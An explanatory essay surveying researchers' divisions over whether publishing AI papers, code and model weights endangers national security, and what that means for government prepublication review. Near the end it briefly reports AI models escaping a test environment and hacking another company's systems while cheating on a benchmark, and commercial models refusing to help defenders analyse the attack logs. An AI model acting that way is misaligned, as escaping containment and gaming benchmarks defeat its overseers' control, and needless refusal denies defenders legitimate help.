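# Is Publishing AI Research a National Security Risk? The Division Among Researchers and What It Means for Government Review

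## What publishing AI research involves and what could make it a security risk

Most research on artificial intelligence (AI) is research on machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs acquire abilities from data instead of following rules that a person wrote. For decades, researchers in universities and companies have published much of what they found. In this field, publishing means making any product of the research available to anyone who wants it, whether a description of a method, computer code, a dataset or a finished model.

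Some researchers think some of this material helps hostile states, terrorists or criminals enough to endanger national security. Others think the danger is small, or that secrecy would make a country less safe. The disagreement matters because governments have considered reviewing AI research before publication, and a reviewer would need to know which material to check and what harm to look for.

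### The parts of a publication

An AI model usually begins as an idea, such as a new way of training. Researchers turn the idea into code, gather data, choose settings and run the training on many processors. Training produces the model's weights, a set of learned numbers. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts what a developer might share into three groups: access to the model itself, material that helps outsiders analyse its risks (documentation, test results, training data) and material that helps them rebuild it (a technical paper, training code, configuration settings). The groups overlap, since rebuilding the same model also requires its original training data.

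Developers can share or withhold each part separately. The Partnership on AI, a coalition that has written publication guidance, points out that a researcher may want to explain an insight while withholding the trained model, or to release the model without disclosing how it was developed. The risk also varies within a single part, since code that trains a model on one processor is less useful to a malicious user than code that scales easily to hundreds.

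*The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) divides the choice into content (what researchers release), timing (when) and distribution (to whom). Their companion paper, *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (2019), lists options for each. Researchers can release anything from a complete working system to a paper with little detail. They can publish at once, set a later date, reassess every few months, or wait for an event such as another group announcing the same result. They can also choose staged release, publishing successively more capable versions and watching for misuse in between, as OpenAI did with its language model GPT-2 in 2019. They can give access to the whole public, to applicants they approve case by case, or to a closed circle of trusted groups.

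Sources differ on how dangerous each part is to publish. One interviewee in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) proposed releasing papers first, then an interface for using the model, and the weights last, once developers understand the system's safety better. Solaiman, however, rates the papers and code that help with replication as high risk, because people can repurpose them. The two views are compatible if they concern different adversaries. A lone criminal gains most from a working tool, while a state laboratory with its own engineers and processors may gain more from a good account of the training method. Ovadya and Whittlestone distinguish a product hazard, where research yields software that an unskilled person can use directly for harm, from a data hazard, where detailed information helps people who have some technical ability but no first-rate researchers. They add an attention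 hazard, where a publication merely alerts someone to a possibility.

### How machine learning became an open field

A research community's publication norms are its shared expectations about what its members publish, when, and to whom. In machine learning, those norms grew out of a dispute over subscription fees. Retraction Watch's *Thousands boycott new Nature journal about machine learning* (2018) recounts that the editorial board of the subscription journal *Machine Learning* resigned in 2001 and founded the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, which is free to read. The main conferences also began making their papers free, and researchers began posting preprints, which are versions of papers put online before peer review. Many leading conferences later pressed authors to release their code and data too.

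In 2018 the publisher Springer Nature announced *Nature Machine Intelligence*, a journal that would charge for access. By 9 May, more than 2,500 researchers had pledged not to write, review or edit for it, according to Times Higher Education's *Machine learning scientists protest as Nature moves into field* (2018). Within a week the number was about 3,000. The signatories also objected to journals that charge authors. *Why are AI Researchers Boycotting a New Nature Journal* (Price, 2018) reports that the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich described the aim as lowering barriers for scientists with little money. Springer Nature answered that selective journals cost more to run and that spreading the cost among many readers was fairer than charging it to a few authors. The journal still opened in January 2019.

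The boycott shows how strongly researchers felt about free access, but they were arguing over who should pay, so it is little evidence of what they would think of a paper that helped someone build a weapon. Ovadya and Whittlestone name two other justifications for openness: it spreads the benefits of research across society, and it lets scientists criticise and build on one another's work. Brent Hecht of Northwestern University told Axios, in *Computer science's public safety question*, that his field had long treated openness as "a fundamental good", but that recent events had made him and his colleagues question that.

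AI research has never been as open in practice as the ideal. Whittlestone and Ovadya observe that few researchers or laboratories always publish working systems, and that they often leave out the models, data or source code needed for a straightforward replication. The reasons are often practical or commercial.

### Papers, weights and customer access

Public argument about "releasing AI" often runs together three acts that leave a developer with very different powers.

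| Act | What the recipient gets | What the developer can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a paper | An account of an idea or method; using it takes skill, data and computing power | Correct or retract the text, though the idea stays known |
| Releasing weights | A working model to run, copy and alter | Offer a newer version, but not recall old copies or watch their use |
| Giving customers access | Answers from a model on machines the developer controls | Monitor use, limit requests, change safeguards, cut off a customer |

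Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, puts the critical boundary at the point where anyone can download a model's weights. The developer can shut the system down before then, but afterward users can remove the safeguards in private. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review guided by more than 100 experts, likewise treats the release of weights as irreversible. A hosting site can deter casual users by deleting its copy, but determined people will find another. The report also distinguishes open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, from open-source models, whose developers also supply training code and data under permissive terms. Most models called open source are only open-weight.

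Researchers now routinely use models whose weights have been released. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reports that among 2026 papers on language models that used a single family of models, 44.0% used an open-weight one, and that Chinese families accounted for 60.5% of all open-weight use. If a country restricted the release of its own developers' weights, researchers could therefore still use open-weight models from other countries.

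Customer access is the most controllable of the three acts, and strictly speaking it is not publication. But it can still let others copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the answers of a stronger one. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found military researchers doing this with the outputs of OpenAI and Anthropic models, as ChinaTechNews reported in *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems* (2026). The researchers did not need either company's weights. Controls can also fail outright. Solaiman records that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its developer first offered access through a hosted service.

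Because of this distinction, a case of misuse through a chatbot is weak evidence that publishing papers is dangerous, and the long record of harmless papers is weak evidence that releasing model weights is safe.

### Four routes to a national security harm

A publication does harm only when somebody acts on it. Ovadya and Whittlestone illustrate the steps with voice cloning, the artificial imitation of a particular person's speech. A fraudster must first learn of the technique and believe that it will help. The fraudster must then turn it into a usable tool, which is easy if a free program exists and hard if there is only a paper. Finally, the fraud must pay well enough to be worth repeating. A technique can stall at any of these steps. Face2Face, a method for changing a person's expressions on video, had existed for three years by 2019, but nobody had built an easy-to-use product from it.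 Its inventors had not released their code. Once a tool is widely used, however, it is hard to withdraw.

Misuse by individuals or groups is the security risk that most resembles ordinary crime or terrorism. The review article *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* describes a group that reversed the scoring in a model for designing medicines, so that it rewarded predicted toxicity instead of penalising it. In under six hours the model proposed tens of thousands of candidate molecules, including known chemical warfare agents. The group published the result as a warning and withheld operational detail. The experiment showed how easily someone could redirect the search, but nobody made or tested the molecules, so it did not show whether the new compounds would work as predicted. An attacker would also still have to make them. According to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major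 AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, AI developers and government AI institutes now treat a major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical terror event as credible.

Publication can also cause harm without any attack, by helping a rival state gain a military or intelligence advantage. Pomfret and Pang (2024) reported for Reuters that six Chinese researchers, some of them from institutions under the Chinese army's leading research academy, had built a military tool called ChatBIT on Llama 2, a model whose weights the American company Meta had released. Meta said the army had no authorisation to use it. The report shows that the researchers used the weights, but not whether the army gained anything it could not have had from another model.

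Third, a research finding can itself be a flaw in a deployed system, which publication would expose. Castro (2026) writes in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* that AI-assisted advances in cryptanalysis (the study of how to break encryption) have revealed weaknesses in systems protecting the digital economy. The established practice in computer security is coordinated disclosure, in which the discoverer first tells those who can repair the flaw and then tells the public after an agreed time. The Partnership on AI explains why this practice works poorly for much other AI research. A program's owner can fix a flaw in it, but if the discovery is a way of making realistic fake video, the weakness lies in human eyesight, and it is unclear whom the discoverer should warn.

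Finally, a publication can speed up progress towards dangerous AI in general, even if it helps no particular attacker. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of R1, a model that works through problems in written steps, but did not fully disclose how it had built the model. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) collects the many replication studies that followed, some of which reached comparable performance with similar training procedures and fully open data. The release sped up the whole field. That is a security harm only if more capable AI is itself hazardous, either because it may escape human control or because dangerous abilities come along with useful ones. Ovadya and Whittlestone call a version of the second concern the conflation problem. For example, researchers cannot develop a system's ability to support people through convincing conversation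 without also developing its ability to manipulate them.

### What a "significant" risk would have to mean

Two people can agree on every fact about a publication and still disagree about whether its risk is significant. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attack would kill 100,000 people, and that a terrorist group has a 1.0% chance of carrying it out within five years if a paper stays unpublished and a 1.1% chance if it is published. One person may consider the added risk negligible because it is only 0.1 percentage points, while another may consider it significant because the attack becomes 10% more likely and the expected death toll rises by 100 (0.001 × 100,000).

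The two sides are arguing about facts only if they set the same thresholds, such as how much harm counts as a security risk. *Dual-use research* is the usual term for work that can serve good or bad ends. One well-known definition, from a 2004 US National Research Council report cited in *One Study, Two Paths*, covers research that someone could misapply to cause "substantial damage" to health, agriculture, the environment, the economy or national security. That excludes minor harms, but "substantial" is as vague as "significant".

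Risk assessments also need to specify the adversary. Zhang proposes describing threat actors by technical sophistication, prior knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time, because a test that assumes a novice is of little use for judging the risk from a well-funded state.

The security risk of a publication depends on its counterfactual uplift, the ability an adversary gains beyond what it would soon have had anyway. For whole models, the usual term is marginal risk, the risk a release adds to that from existing models and other technologies. Estimating marginal risk requires an agreed baseline, which Zhang notes is often hard to establish. The result also depends on whether releases are assessed one at a time or together. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a series of releases, each adding an acceptable amount of risk, can add up to a large increase. So a researcher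 who says that no single paper matters and another who worries about the steady flow of papers may both be right.

An assessment of the risk should also count the effect on defenders, since publication may help them find countermeasures. The offence-defence balance of disclosure describes whether it helps those who would do harm more than those who would prevent it. Evidence could settle a claim of roughly this form: over a stated period, publishing this material rather than withholding it raises, by at least a specified amount, the chance that a specified kind of adversary causes harm of a specified size, after allowing for what defenders learn. People who agreed on that claim could still disagree about whether to publish, because restriction has its own drawbacks, including a greater concentration of power in a few wealthy laboratories and nations, and people weigh those drawbacks differently.

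### Review before publication

Prepublication review assesses a work's possible harm before publication. Who conducts the review determines what the reviewers know and can enforce.

A conference or journal can ask peer reviewers to consider a paper's likely effects. NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, has required authors to discuss the broader social impact of their work. Peer reviewers understand the methods, but the Partnership on AI notes that researchers seldom have training in risk assessment. A conference that rejects a paper also cannot stop its author from posting it online.

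A company can hold back its employees' work altogether. Internal review ranges from a simple checklist to approval in several stages. Google stated in 2019 that it reviewed research for potential abuse before sharing it, weighing the scale of benefit and harm, how unusual the work was and what could reduce the danger. But a company that reviews its own research also has an interest in the decision. It may publish to improve its reputation or, as the Partnership on AI warns, cite safety when it really wants to protect intellectual property.

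Government-backed review is any review that a state runs, requires, funds or endorses, whether voluntary or compulsory. Officials can draw on classified intelligence about adversaries, which AI developers do not have, and a state can make its decisions legally binding. In the United States, policy and law both limit that power. A 1985 presidential directive, NSDD-189, concerns fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*, an article on hazardous biology, says the directive leaves only two options, open publication or classification, unless the government invokes export controls. American courts also rarely allow prior restraint, a government order that stops speech before publication.

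## The positions researchers take

Researchers who disagree about publication usually disagree about whether the risk is significant and who should decide what to withhold. These questions are separate, so a researcher can think the risk is grave but not trust any government to manage it, or think the risk is modest but still welcome government review of the few papers that are risky.

A full case for withholding research needs four premises. Publication must give an adversary something it would not soon have had anyway. Publication must also help attackers more than defenders. Withholding must keep the material from the adversary, who may steal or rediscover it. And someone must be fit to decide what to withhold, because people can abuse that power. Few researchers reject all four premises, and the main camps differ in which one they dispute.

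| Position | Is the risk significant? | Who should decide? | What it denies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open by default | Sometimes, but concentrated control is worse | Each researcher or developer, with openness as the norm | That anyone can safely hold the power to withhold |
| The risk is overstated | Much less than AI companies claim | Nobody needs new powers | That publication gives adversaries much they lack |
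| Restraint in rare cases | Yes, in a few technical areas | Researchers and their institutions | That openness is right for every result |
| Withhold general advances | Yes, for most work that makes AI more capable | The researcher or laboratory, perhaps with state help | That a result with no obvious harmful use is safe to publish |
| State control of a few fields | Yes, where the possible harm is very large | A government | That researchers and companies can manage the risk alone |

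### Open by default

Andrew Ng is one of the best-known defenders of open AI research. He co-founded the research group Google Brain and has been chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu, as Gardels notes in *China's Open AI Models Are Advancing Its Global Soft Power*. In 2026, Ng argued that AI advanced because researchers gave their results away, including the paper in which his former team introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. He also argued that whoever controls access to the strongest systems can use that control against competitors or other countries, and that a company can cite safety as its reason. He concluded that researchers should share their work freely, under laws and norms that let everyone compete on equal terms.

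He had two recent events in mind. Anthropic had restricted customers from using its model Claude Fable 5 to build competing language models. The US Commerce Department had then issued an export-control order that forced Anthropic to take Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, fully offline, as Stanford HAI recounts in *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026). Both events support the premise that a gatekeeper can cut people off abruptly, but they concerned customer access rather than publication. Downloadable weights would have replaced the model that customers lost, but a published paper would not have.

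James Landay, a director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, told the institute that nearly every major advance in the architecture of AI models came from published work that others could study and build on. If the leading work is no longer published, the next generation of researchers can only refine what a handful of companies choose to disclose. Landay also wants universities to build leading systems, so his own institution would gain from the policy he recommends.

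Supporters of openness can accept that publication carries risks. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter from companies to US policymakers, acknowledges that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". It argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Its case for openness therefore depends on claims about both defence and power.

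Ng is also wary of governments. In a letter to readers in *Qwen3.7-Max Challenges Google for Third Place*, he advised those unsure of finding the right balance to slow down, since "often, no regulation will be better than over-regulation". His advice concerns regulation in general and would not rule out a narrow rule for a well-understood danger.

### The charge that the risk is overstated

Some critics say that AI companies exaggerate the danger because they profit from it. Ng shared a stage with Geoffrey Hinton and Fei-Fei Li in August 2026, and *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge* (Buntz, 2026) reports that he accused prominent laboratories of fearmongering to "drive laws that crack down on open-weight models". David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, calls Anthropic's strategy regulatory capture. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV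 for AI* (Fortune, 2026) explains that he means the company uses fear to obtain strict rules that only it can easily meet.

The economic half of this argument is sound. Anthropic and OpenAI earn money by selling access to models that only they hold, and free alternatives put pressure on their prices. Axios observed in *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) that a company's business model can help predict its position on open weights. Supporters of open models can have a financial interest too, as Nvidia sells more chips when more organisations run their own models. But the prediction sometimes fails, since Google and OpenAI offer mostly closed models and still signed the letter.

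Academics also have a stake in whether models are open. Yoav Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, admits in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026) that open models are a lifeline for academic research, including his own. He thinks self-interest drives most of the debate, but he does not dismiss the security argument. He writes that safeguards on a closed model can fail, but he still distinguishes closed models from open ones, comparing the difference to locking a pistol in a cabinet versus leaving it on the table.

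A company can profit from a true warning, so its motive is weak evidence of the size of the risk. Motive matters most when outsiders cannot check the claim. Any competent group can test a model whose weights are public, but when a company describes the dangers of a model it has not released, the public must rely on the company's account. That reliance is a reason to demand independent testing, but a poor reason to ignore the warning. Commercial interest can also lead companies to understate a danger. Hinton, who shares some of Ng's suspicion of the laboratories, told the same audience that every industry would prefer to avoid regulation, as tobacco companies did.

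Ng acknowledged that AI poses cybersecurity risks but complained that hype distorts their size. Nvidia makes a similar argument in a blog post quoted by Axios, conceding that people can misuse open models but adding that such risks "are not unique to open systems". That is true, but the risks could still be larger when anyone can download the model. Whether they are depends on how much more harm people could do with a downloadable model than without one.

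### Restraint in rare cases, judged by researchers

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) was the first broad statement of a middle position. Its 26 authors included academics, three OpenAI employees and staff of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. They argued that AI is dual-use, and that sharing every new capability and algorithm by default gives malicious actors more powerful tools. Citing coordinated disclosure in computer security as a precedent, they asked whether AI researchers should withhold some of their findings or delay publishing them.

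*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) proposed further study of several mechanisms but did not recommend a rule. One mechanism was a risk assessment before publication in areas of special concern, such as digital security and adversarial machine learning, which studies how to deceive AI models with specially made inputs. The report also suggested sharing some results only among organisations with good security and suitable ethical norms. Offensive security research, for instance, might help a trusted group find flaws but do harm if it spread widely.

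The group asked whether compulsory assessment would be premature before AI was common in critical systems and before anyone knew which research mattered most for security. The first doubt has weakened, since by July 2026 the research institute Ai2, which develops open models, was describing AI as becoming "critical infrastructure" in *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026). The second doubt remains because researchers still disagree about which findings are dangerous.

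Brundage and colleagues also foresaw Ng's complaint. They warned researchers not to use fear of misuse as an excuse when the real motive was competition, and asked anyone who introduced new restrictions to explain them publicly. They did not expect restrictions on code to work fully, since some people would not comply and well-funded adversaries could turn to espionage. Their case for restraint is therefore stronger when the aim is to stop criminals than when it is to stop major states.

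Leaving the decision to researchers creates another problem, which theorists call the unilateralist's curse. When several groups can each take an irreversible step alone, the group that most underestimates the danger decides for everyone. Suppose ten teams make the same dangerous discovery, and each independently has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Careful judgement by most of the teams would not prevent this, but a common rule would, provided all ten followed it.

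Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, apply the same reasoning to the race to build very capable AI, where the least cautious laboratory may be the most willing to press ahead. They recommend that each laboratory create a review board that includes members of its safety and security teams. They also suggest that laboratories store withheld findings in private, time-stamped repositories. The time stamps could let researchers prove later that they were first, which would remove one motive for publishing early.

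### Withholding work that makes AI more capable

For some researchers, the danger lies in faster progress across the whole field, so looking for a specific misuse would miss most of it. Tamsin Leake is co-founder and head of research at Orthogonal, a group working on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Leake's *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI* (2024) is among the most sweeping statements of this view. It has four steps:

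1. Building an AI far more intelligent than people is easier than building one that is also aligned.
2. More people, with more money, are working on the easier task.
3. A published insight will therefore usually help them more than it helps alignment researchers, even if it came from safety research.
4. Survival depends on which group finishes first, so researchers should share ideas about AI only in private, with people they trust.

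Leake suggests, but is not sure, that telling the public how powerful AI is does more harm than good, because people who respond by trying to build it may do more damage than frightened people can prevent.

Other alignment researchers disputed the third step. They replied that ideas are plentiful, but knowledge of which ones work is scarce. They also argued that most papers have no effect on the leading laboratories, and that researchers who are too frightened to discuss ideas will understand the technology less well. One critic nevertheless accepted that anyone who had found a cheaper way to train models and confirmed it by experiment should think again before publishing. The disagreement is therefore partly about how often safety research produces such results, and neither side settled that question with data.

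Wasil and colleagues defend a milder version. They argue that a laboratory cannot take back what it has published, so it has a reason to wait when it is very unsure. Having fewer well-informed competitors would also reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety. They accept that secrecy can deny outside safety researchers the information they need to find flaws. They also require that the leading laboratories be reasonably responsible, because otherwise concentrating power in a few firms could be undesirable. Ng and Landay reject the policy largely because they doubt that this condition holds.

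Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, reached a similar conclusion by considering rivalry between states. In the chapter *Lock Down the Labs* of his book-length manuscript *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), he argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual work as well as people, would decide military competition. He therefore regarded the methods for building it as defence secrets that laboratories should protect from China with government help. He considered training methods more urgent to protect than model weights, because he believed laboratories were already inventing the methods for AGI, while the weights of 2024's models would soon matter little.

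He estimated the value of those methods by assuming that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of √10, or about 3.2, each year. Two years of secret progress would then be worth ten times as much computing power, and four years a hundred times. He also estimated that US export controls on chips raised Chinese laboratories' computing costs about threefold, which equals roughly one year of algorithmic progress. The calculation depends on Chinese researchers not finding the same improvements themselves.

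Aschenbrenner is mainly concerned with theft, since by his account the leading laboratories had already stopped publishing their advances. He joked that they were sharing them with Chinese researchers but not with American ones. Withholding research without good security does have this weakness, because a country's own academics lose access to the research while a foreign intelligence service may still get it.

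Aschenbrenner cites the physicist Enrico Fermi, who in 1940 reluctantly agreed not to publish measurements showing that graphite could be used in a nuclear reactor. In early 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe measured graphite incorrectly and judged it unsuitable. The German project could not check his figure against Fermi's and turned to heavy water instead, which Aschenbrenner considers a decisive mistake. If he is right, withholding one paper can matter a great deal when a rival is about to make an error the paper would correct. A method that saves computing power is a different kind of secret, because a rival without it can still reach the same result by using more computing power.

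Events since 2024 have not settled his argument. He predicted that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months, and by July 2026 the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 was approaching the performance of the leading American models. But Chinese laboratories could have made this progress through their own research, or through distillation from American models, without stealing any training secrets. In *AI Timelines and National Security*, Kannegieter (2024) questions the assumptions behind another premise, that AGI is close.

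Some people who share the fear of dangerous AI oppose secrecy. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* estimates that three to nine months typically pass between a laboratory achieving a new capability and announcing it. Its author expects leaders to lengthen that gap, partly to avoid a public backlash, while only a few teams inside the company know what the newest systems can do. Another objection is that security strong enough to keep out a major state would slow safety research a lot, and capability research too, according to *Implications of the AI security gap*.

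### State control of a few sensitive fields

Researchers who want the government to decide what is published argue that laboratories are poorly placed to do so. A company bears only part of the harm that a terrorist or hostile state could do with its work, and it loses money or reputation by holding back. Aschenbrenner adds that only a government can vet staff intensively, threaten leakers with prison and draw on the expertise of its intelligence agencies. It does not follow that a government should control all AI research, and the more common proposals cover a narrow range of dangers.

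Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who co-wrote the 2018 paper while at OpenAI, has made one such proposal. In Anthropic's statement of July 2026, he called for compulsory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. He welcomed proposals to exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities. He bases his position on the fear that a model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence takes years. He accepts that testing would have to be global, and include China, to be effective.

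Anthropic sells closed models, so it could benefit if the tests held back competitors with open models. But the same tests would apply to Anthropic, and Amodei's proposal covers models, not papers. Tests can show what a model can do, but someone must still decide how much danger is acceptable. Under a compulsory scheme, the state or whoever it appoints would make that decision.

Officials have given the clearest support to state control of research itself. In December 2026, VandeHei reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the Trump administration had asked laboratories to pause work on mathematics that might help to break encryption. Two days later, Barrett (2026) reported in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that the National Security Agency disputed such accounts. Castro, who writes for the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, opposes limits of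 this kind. He argues that if fewer researchers can look for weaknesses, consumers, businesses and the government will be more exposed to attack.

Hinton defends public authority more generally. He compares AI development to a car's accelerator and regulation to its steering wheel, and says that society cannot leave the rules to people like Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. This is an argument for regulating AI companies, but it does not commit him to government review of scientific papers, which would place a different burden on different people.

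### Different answers for different outputs

Many researchers would treat papers and model weights differently. Li told the Las Vegas audience that "open versus closed" is too crude a choice. In nuclear physics, she said, scientific publications are generally open while governments tightly control materials such as uranium. Her comparison suggests keeping AI papers open while restricting AI's equivalent of uranium, perhaps the weights of the most dangerous models or the chips needed to train them.

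The nuclear comparison has exceptions, since physicists withheld some scientific results, including Fermi's graphite paper, when they believed a rival could use them. AI is also harder to control than uranium because model weights are computer files that cost almost nothing to copy.

Amodei's position is similarly divided. He calls open weights without dangerous capabilities a public good and opposes banning them, but he wants to keep advanced chips out of China. His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI, and he says it makes no difference to that fear whether the government's models are open. He suggests that the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret for China's army and security service. Restricting American publications would address that danger only if the Chinese developers needed those publications.

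Leake and Aschenbrenner worry more about ideas than finished models, at least for now, because they fear what others will build next. Landay also ranks methods and data above weights, but he is arguing for more openness. He calls releasing weights alone "open distribution", and wants developers to also release their code, their tools, and either the training data or an account of it that others can audit. A policy of releasing weights while withholding the method would therefore disappoint both Leake and Landay.

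### How positions moved in 2025 and 2026

A 2025 Davos panel on AGI already included most of these disagreements. Digital Watch's *The Dawn of Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) records that Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the model-sharing company Hugging Face, stressed open source as a route to democratic AI. Ng favoured responsible development within existing rules, while Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of modern machine learning, called for regulation and very large investment in safety research. Digital Watch's *Next Phase of Intelligence* reports that Bengio and the other speakers at a later Davos panel agreed on many limits of current AI systems but differed over open-source development.

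Companies had meanwhile moved away from open science, which Stanford HAI's *Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good* attributes to commercial pressure and fierce competition. Governance had also lagged behind the spread of capable open models. *Beyond the Binary*, a February 2026 review of policy in several countries, found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when or how to release advanced models openly.

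The argument became a public quarrel in July 2026. Axios reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* that the two companies had been warning US policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a researcher who advised the Biden White House on technology, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". The arrival of Kimi K3 then prompted companies to organise in defence of open weights, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

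An open letter of 24 July urged Washington to avoid "premature restrictions". It began with 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face, and had 235 by 2 August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, endorsed the letter in a post quoted by Fortune (2026), writing that the world needs both closed and open models at the frontier.

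OpenAI was one of the later signatories, although it had recently warned about open models. The two positions are compatible, because a company can lobby for oversight of open models without opposing them. OpenAI had asked for a national system to evaluate new models, and had also said that Chinese progress was no argument against openness.

Anthropic did not sign the letter. Amodei replied on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban, and he agreed with much of the letter, including its points about access and competition. He rejected its claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought it at least as likely to help attackers more. By then the two sides were closer on policy than their rhetoric suggested, since both opposed a ban and disagreed mainly on that factual question.

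Each side could also draw on the same security breach. That month OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark. Axios treated this as a test of Amodei's warning about models that nobody can recall. But the models were under their developer's control at the time, so the breach shows what capable AI can do without showing how much risk releasing weights adds. Supporters of openness could point to the aftermath, when commercial closed models refused to analyse the attack logs because of security concerns and Hugging Face used open models on its own machines instead. The refusals hindered a defender, although a closed provider could reduce this problem by giving verified security teams wider access.

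On 28 July, 1,324 employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development, Willison reports. Amodei signed it, as did Jack Clark of Anthropic, another of the 2018 authors. Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, also signed, although OpenAI had just signed the letter in favour of open weights.

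## Whether a publication gives adversaries something they lack

The case for withholding research begins with counterfactual uplift, the ability an adversary gains beyond what it would soon have had anyway. Measuring it means comparing a future in which researchers publish the material with one in which they withhold it. For a particular adversary, harmful act and period, a simple formula expresses it:

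Uplift = P(adversary gains the ability | publication) − P(adversary gains the ability | no publication)

An adversary that would gain the ability anyway still benefits if publication lets it do so sooner. That benefit is better measured in months or years than as a probability.

Usefulness is a weaker test because it ignores what adversaries could have done without the publication. Llama 2 was clearly useful to the builders of ChatBIT, but it gave them almost no uplift if another model would have served equally well. Evidence that an adversary has cited, downloaded or used a publication is therefore not enough to show that it gave them something they lacked.

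In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue that publication most helps adversaries in a "Goldilocks zone" of capability, who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. A publication can therefore help some adversaries much more than others.

| Adversary | Time needed if researchers withhold the method | Time needed if they publish it | Gain |
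|---|---|---|---|
| Leading state laboratory | 9 months (6 to discover, 3 to apply) | 3 months | 6 months |
| Competent but smaller programme | 5 years (4 to discover, 1 to apply) | 1 year | 4 years |
| Small group without engineers or processors | Never | Never | None |

Which adversaries gain most from a publication depends on what is published. Shevlane and Dafoe note that an idea matters most to strong teams that could not quite have found it themselves, code matters most to people who could not have written it from the paper, and weights matter most to people who cannot afford the training.

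### Independent discovery

Laboratories often work on the same problems at the same time. In 2026, for example, several American companies separately told the government of fast progress on mathematics relevant to encryption, as VandeHei reported. An adversary's researchers may likewise reach a result soon after others first discover it.

A few cases suggest how long a secret can last. Two master's students replicated GPT-2 while OpenAI was still withholding its largest version. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1 without publishing the training method. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, a model of the same kind that performed about as well, with a paper that described much of DeepSeek's method. Replications of R1 followed within about 100 days.

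By this crude comparison, the published method spread only slightly faster than the unpublished one. But DeepSeek was already a leading laboratory, while many of the groups that replicated R1 had far fewer resources. Publication may therefore have done more to let additional people use the method than to speed up the strongest rivals.

Such examples probably make secrets look shorter-lived than they are. Outsiders usually learn of an unpublished method when somebody reproduces or reveals it, so the record omits secrets that nobody has rediscovered. Rivals also get a hint that an approach works when a product that uses it goes on sale. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) cite the concept of a reasoning model as something outsiders easily notice, whereas a subtle training trick may leave no visible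 sign. They write that some innovations give an advantage for only weeks, while others might remain valuable for years.

Researchers sometimes argue that withholding a paper is pointless because another group will soon publish the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should disregard this argument, because if every group relied on it, every group would publish, even if they all preferred that nobody did. They suggest that researchers instead ask which decision they would want the whole field to make.

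Their advice to disregard what others might publish suits a field that can act together, but a government's rules usually bind researchers in only one country. An American reviewer who ignored work that a Chinese laboratory was about to publish would overestimate what secrecy could achieve. National reviewers would do better to disregard only what other domestic groups might publish, since the same rule would cover them, and to take into account what foreign groups would publish.

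### Unwritten skill and computing power

Even a complete paper leaves out much of what its authors know, because people acquire tacit knowledge by doing the work and do not, or cannot, write it down. In machine learning, this includes knowing how to judge which experiments to run and recognise why a training run has gone wrong. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *How useful is the information you get* argued that reading everything inside a laboratory would teach a person less than running experiments there.

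Brass-Gershovich and colleagues conclude that a stolen training recipe is useful only to someone with enough computing power, data and engineering talent to apply it, although a thief without them could sell it to someone better equipped. They give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Obtaining the method before its publication would not have given anyone a working model, but a developer already able to train language models could have used it to improve every model it built afterwards.

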